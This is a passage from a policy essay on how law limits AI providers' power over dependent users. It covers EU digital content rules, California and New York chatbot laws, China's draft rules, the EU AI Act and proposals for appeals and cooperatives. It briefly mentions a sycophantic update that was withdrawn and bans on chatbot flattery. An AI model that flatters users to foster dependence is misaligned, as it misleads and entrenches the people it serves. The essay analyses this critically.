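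EU consumer law offers a limited version of this protection. Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive (2019) restricts changes to a digital service beyond those needed to keep it up to the agreed standard. The company may make such changes only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, and it may not charge extra for them. If a change would harm the consumer's use of the service more than slightly, the company must warn her reasonably in advance. She can then usually end the contract free of charge within thirty days, unless she can keep the unmodified version at no extra cost. The directive thus covers something close to the GPT-4o case, but it protects consumers, so it would not cover the shop owner, who uses the assistant for business, even if the shop were in the EU.

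A sensible rule would exempt urgent safety changes, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic update, from the notice requirement but require the provider to explain them afterwards. Someone outside the company would need to review those explanations, because a provider could otherwise avoid giving notice by calling ordinary changes urgent.

Notice still leaves the decision with the provider, as did the earlier contract that let it double the price after ninety days.

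### Getting a decision reversed

A user who gives a thumbs-down tells the provider that she is unhappy, and the provider decides what to do about it. An effective appeal would go to someone outside the company who could order it to reopen her account or hand over her records. The provider would have to state its reasons and produce the relevant logs. She would also need to keep the service during the appeal, because a dependent customer who loses her assistant for three months may have to settle even if her case is strong.

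The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that McCammon calls power "deliberatively isolated" when nothing constrains its holder except the holder's own view of what to do. Suppose a society lets one man punish another as he likes, then enforces a rule that allows the stocks but forbids whipping. The rule is still terrible, but the punisher's own judgement no longer decides everything. An independent appeal would similarly limit the provider, which could still close accounts but would not have the final say on the shop owner's conduct.

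This check works best for decisions about one person. It would make her safer in criticising the provider, if the rules also forbade retaliation against people who complain. It is less suited to changes that affect everyone, since one customer should not be able to block an update that millions of others want. An appeal panel might instead order the provider to keep the old version available to her for a time. If the provider raised its price, the panel could hold it to its contract, but she would lose if the contract allowed the increase.

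She also has to know that there is something to challenge. She no longer compares wholesalers herself, so someone else has to check on her behalf, which is a reason for outside inspection.

### What the law covered in December 2026

Outside rules can protect users even if they don't notice a problem, as long as someone inspects the provider and can punish it. By December 2026, several governments had written rules for chatbots, but most of those rules concerned children, suicide and deception.

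The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems able to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must say the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they refer people to crisis services.

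People can sue under this law if they suffer "injury in fact" from a violation. A court can order the operator to stop and award the person's actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This suits visible harm, but a contented adult who can no longer manage alone would struggle to point to either a violation or an injury. The law also excludes bots used only for a business's operations or for some kinds of productivity work, so it probably doesn't cover the shop owner's assistant if she uses a product built for that purpose.

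An earlier version of the bill would have required regular independent third-party audits, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, but the final text does not require them. California returned to the idea in September 2026. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that developers must now assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. The new laws also limit children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

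*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, in force since November 2025, requires AI companions to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Companions must also remind users at the start of each session and every three hours that they are talking to an AI, as the Rockland County Business Journal explains.

A second New York law goes well beyond this, but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of feature that operators may not offer to minors, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. Some concern visible harm, such as encouraging self-harm. Others concern likely causes of dependency. The chatbot may not flatter the user, imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with them, or use personal matters that they mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.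 This last rule should make a young person less attached to one chatbot and make switching easier, because a rival would have almost as much information about them.

The New York law is weaker on engagement. It forbids responses that pursue engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails, so an operator can presumably keep optimising for return visits if the guardrails hold. Its definition of a chatbot is broad enough to include general assistants, but it exempts systems that businesses use internally. The law therefore again does not cover the shop owner, this time even if her assistant is a general one.

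The enforcement provisions come closest to what republicans ask for. New York's attorney general can act when a company is about to break the law, before anyone is harmed, and can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Any contract term that waives the company's liability is void.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, addressed dependency more directly in draft rules on human-like AI interaction services, which it published for comment in December 2025. The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social contact or making users dependent. It also required them to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, let people leave companionship services easily, and give notice when they withdrew features. The ban on dependency as a goal would be hard to apply to the feedback loop described earlier, in which a provider aims only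 at approval and dependency is a by-product.

The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Small biases in advice about wholesalers would probably not qualify. The Next Web (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Users have much less power than the Commission. Maas points out that, according to the Act's introductory text, organisations using high-risk systems "could involve relevant stakeholders", which leaves the choice to the organisations.

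| Provision | Does it address visible harm? | Does it address dependency? | Does it limit the provider's power over users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide procedures in California and New York | Yes | No | Very little |
| Reminders every two or three hours | Partly | Slightly, for long sessions | No |
| New York's ban on flattery, simulated relationships and long memory | Partly | Yes, for minors and users of unchecked age | It limits how the chatbot behaves, but not its price or its withdrawal |
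| China's draft ban on dependency as a design goal | Partly | Yes, if officials can prove the goal | Partly, through the rules on leaving and notice |
| The EU's right to a copy of one's data | No | It makes leaving easier but does not restore skill | Yes, by lowering exit cost |
| The EU's rules on changes to digital services | Only indirectly | No | Yes, but only for consumers |

The older, general laws on data and contracts limit providers' power more than most of the new chatbot laws do. Legislators wrote the chatbot laws largely in response to injuries to children, so those laws concentrate on injury. Extending consumer law to small businesses would be a better first step towards protecting the shop owner than extending the rules on companion chatbots to her assistant.

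### Where the checks run out

If every provider reserves the right to rewrite its terms, switching providers only lets the shop owner choose which company has that power over her. As in the earlier case of the four companies, she would also need rules that bind every provider.

Simpson doubts that anyone controls a decision through a tiny share of the vote, which is a problem for collective control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that settling for a "fair share" of control brings in a moral judgement about what is fair. An assistant with a billion users serves more people than live in almost any state. If the provider had to answer to a panel of 500 users, drawn at random every month, the shop owner's chance of serving in any year would be about 1 in 170,000. Such a panel might restrain the company very well, but she would not be the one restraining it.

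One response is to reduce the number of decisions that everyone has to make together. A billion people may need a common rule on whether an assistant should explain how to make a weapon, but they don't need one on whether the shop owner keeps last year's version, what the assistant remembers about her, or where she stores her records. If the law gave each user control over these choices, the size of the service would matter much less.

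Another response is to make the services smaller. Maas discusses the political theorist James Muldoon's proposal that the public should own digital services and run them at the smallest workable level, whether local, regional, national or global. For example, a thousand shopkeepers might jointly run a downloaded model, with one vote each. Each shopkeeper would have real influence, especially if she attended meetings, but the others could still outvote her on something she cares about, so she would also need a right of appeal against the cooperative.

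A strong regulator can replace some domination by private parties, which Roman republicans called *dominium*, with domination by the state, which they called *imperium*. Maas worries that industry has too much influence, because private bodies that often use companies' own employees will write the technical standards under the AI Act. But officials could also have too much influence over companies. Someone with the power to close a service might privately ask the provider to make its assistant less helpful to people challenging a planning decision, and a user would see only a rather discouraging letter.

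Enforcement can also disappear for reasons unrelated to users. The law firm Nelson Mullins describes a federal executive order of December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold funding from states with onerous ones. Protection that depends on one government's current policy is more secure than a company's promise, but it can end when the policy changes.

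The usual republican answer is to check the regulator too, by requiring it to publish its rules and orders and letting courts review them. New York's law partly does this, since the attorney general has to ask a court for an order. But the remedies can include shutting a chatbot down, as Levy reports, and the law's text does not guarantee users notice or a copy of their records. Someone who depended on the chatbot would lose it as suddenly as if the company had closed it. Unless the danger is immediate, a regulator that closes a service should have to give users the same warning and chance to take their records elsewhere that it would demand from the provider.
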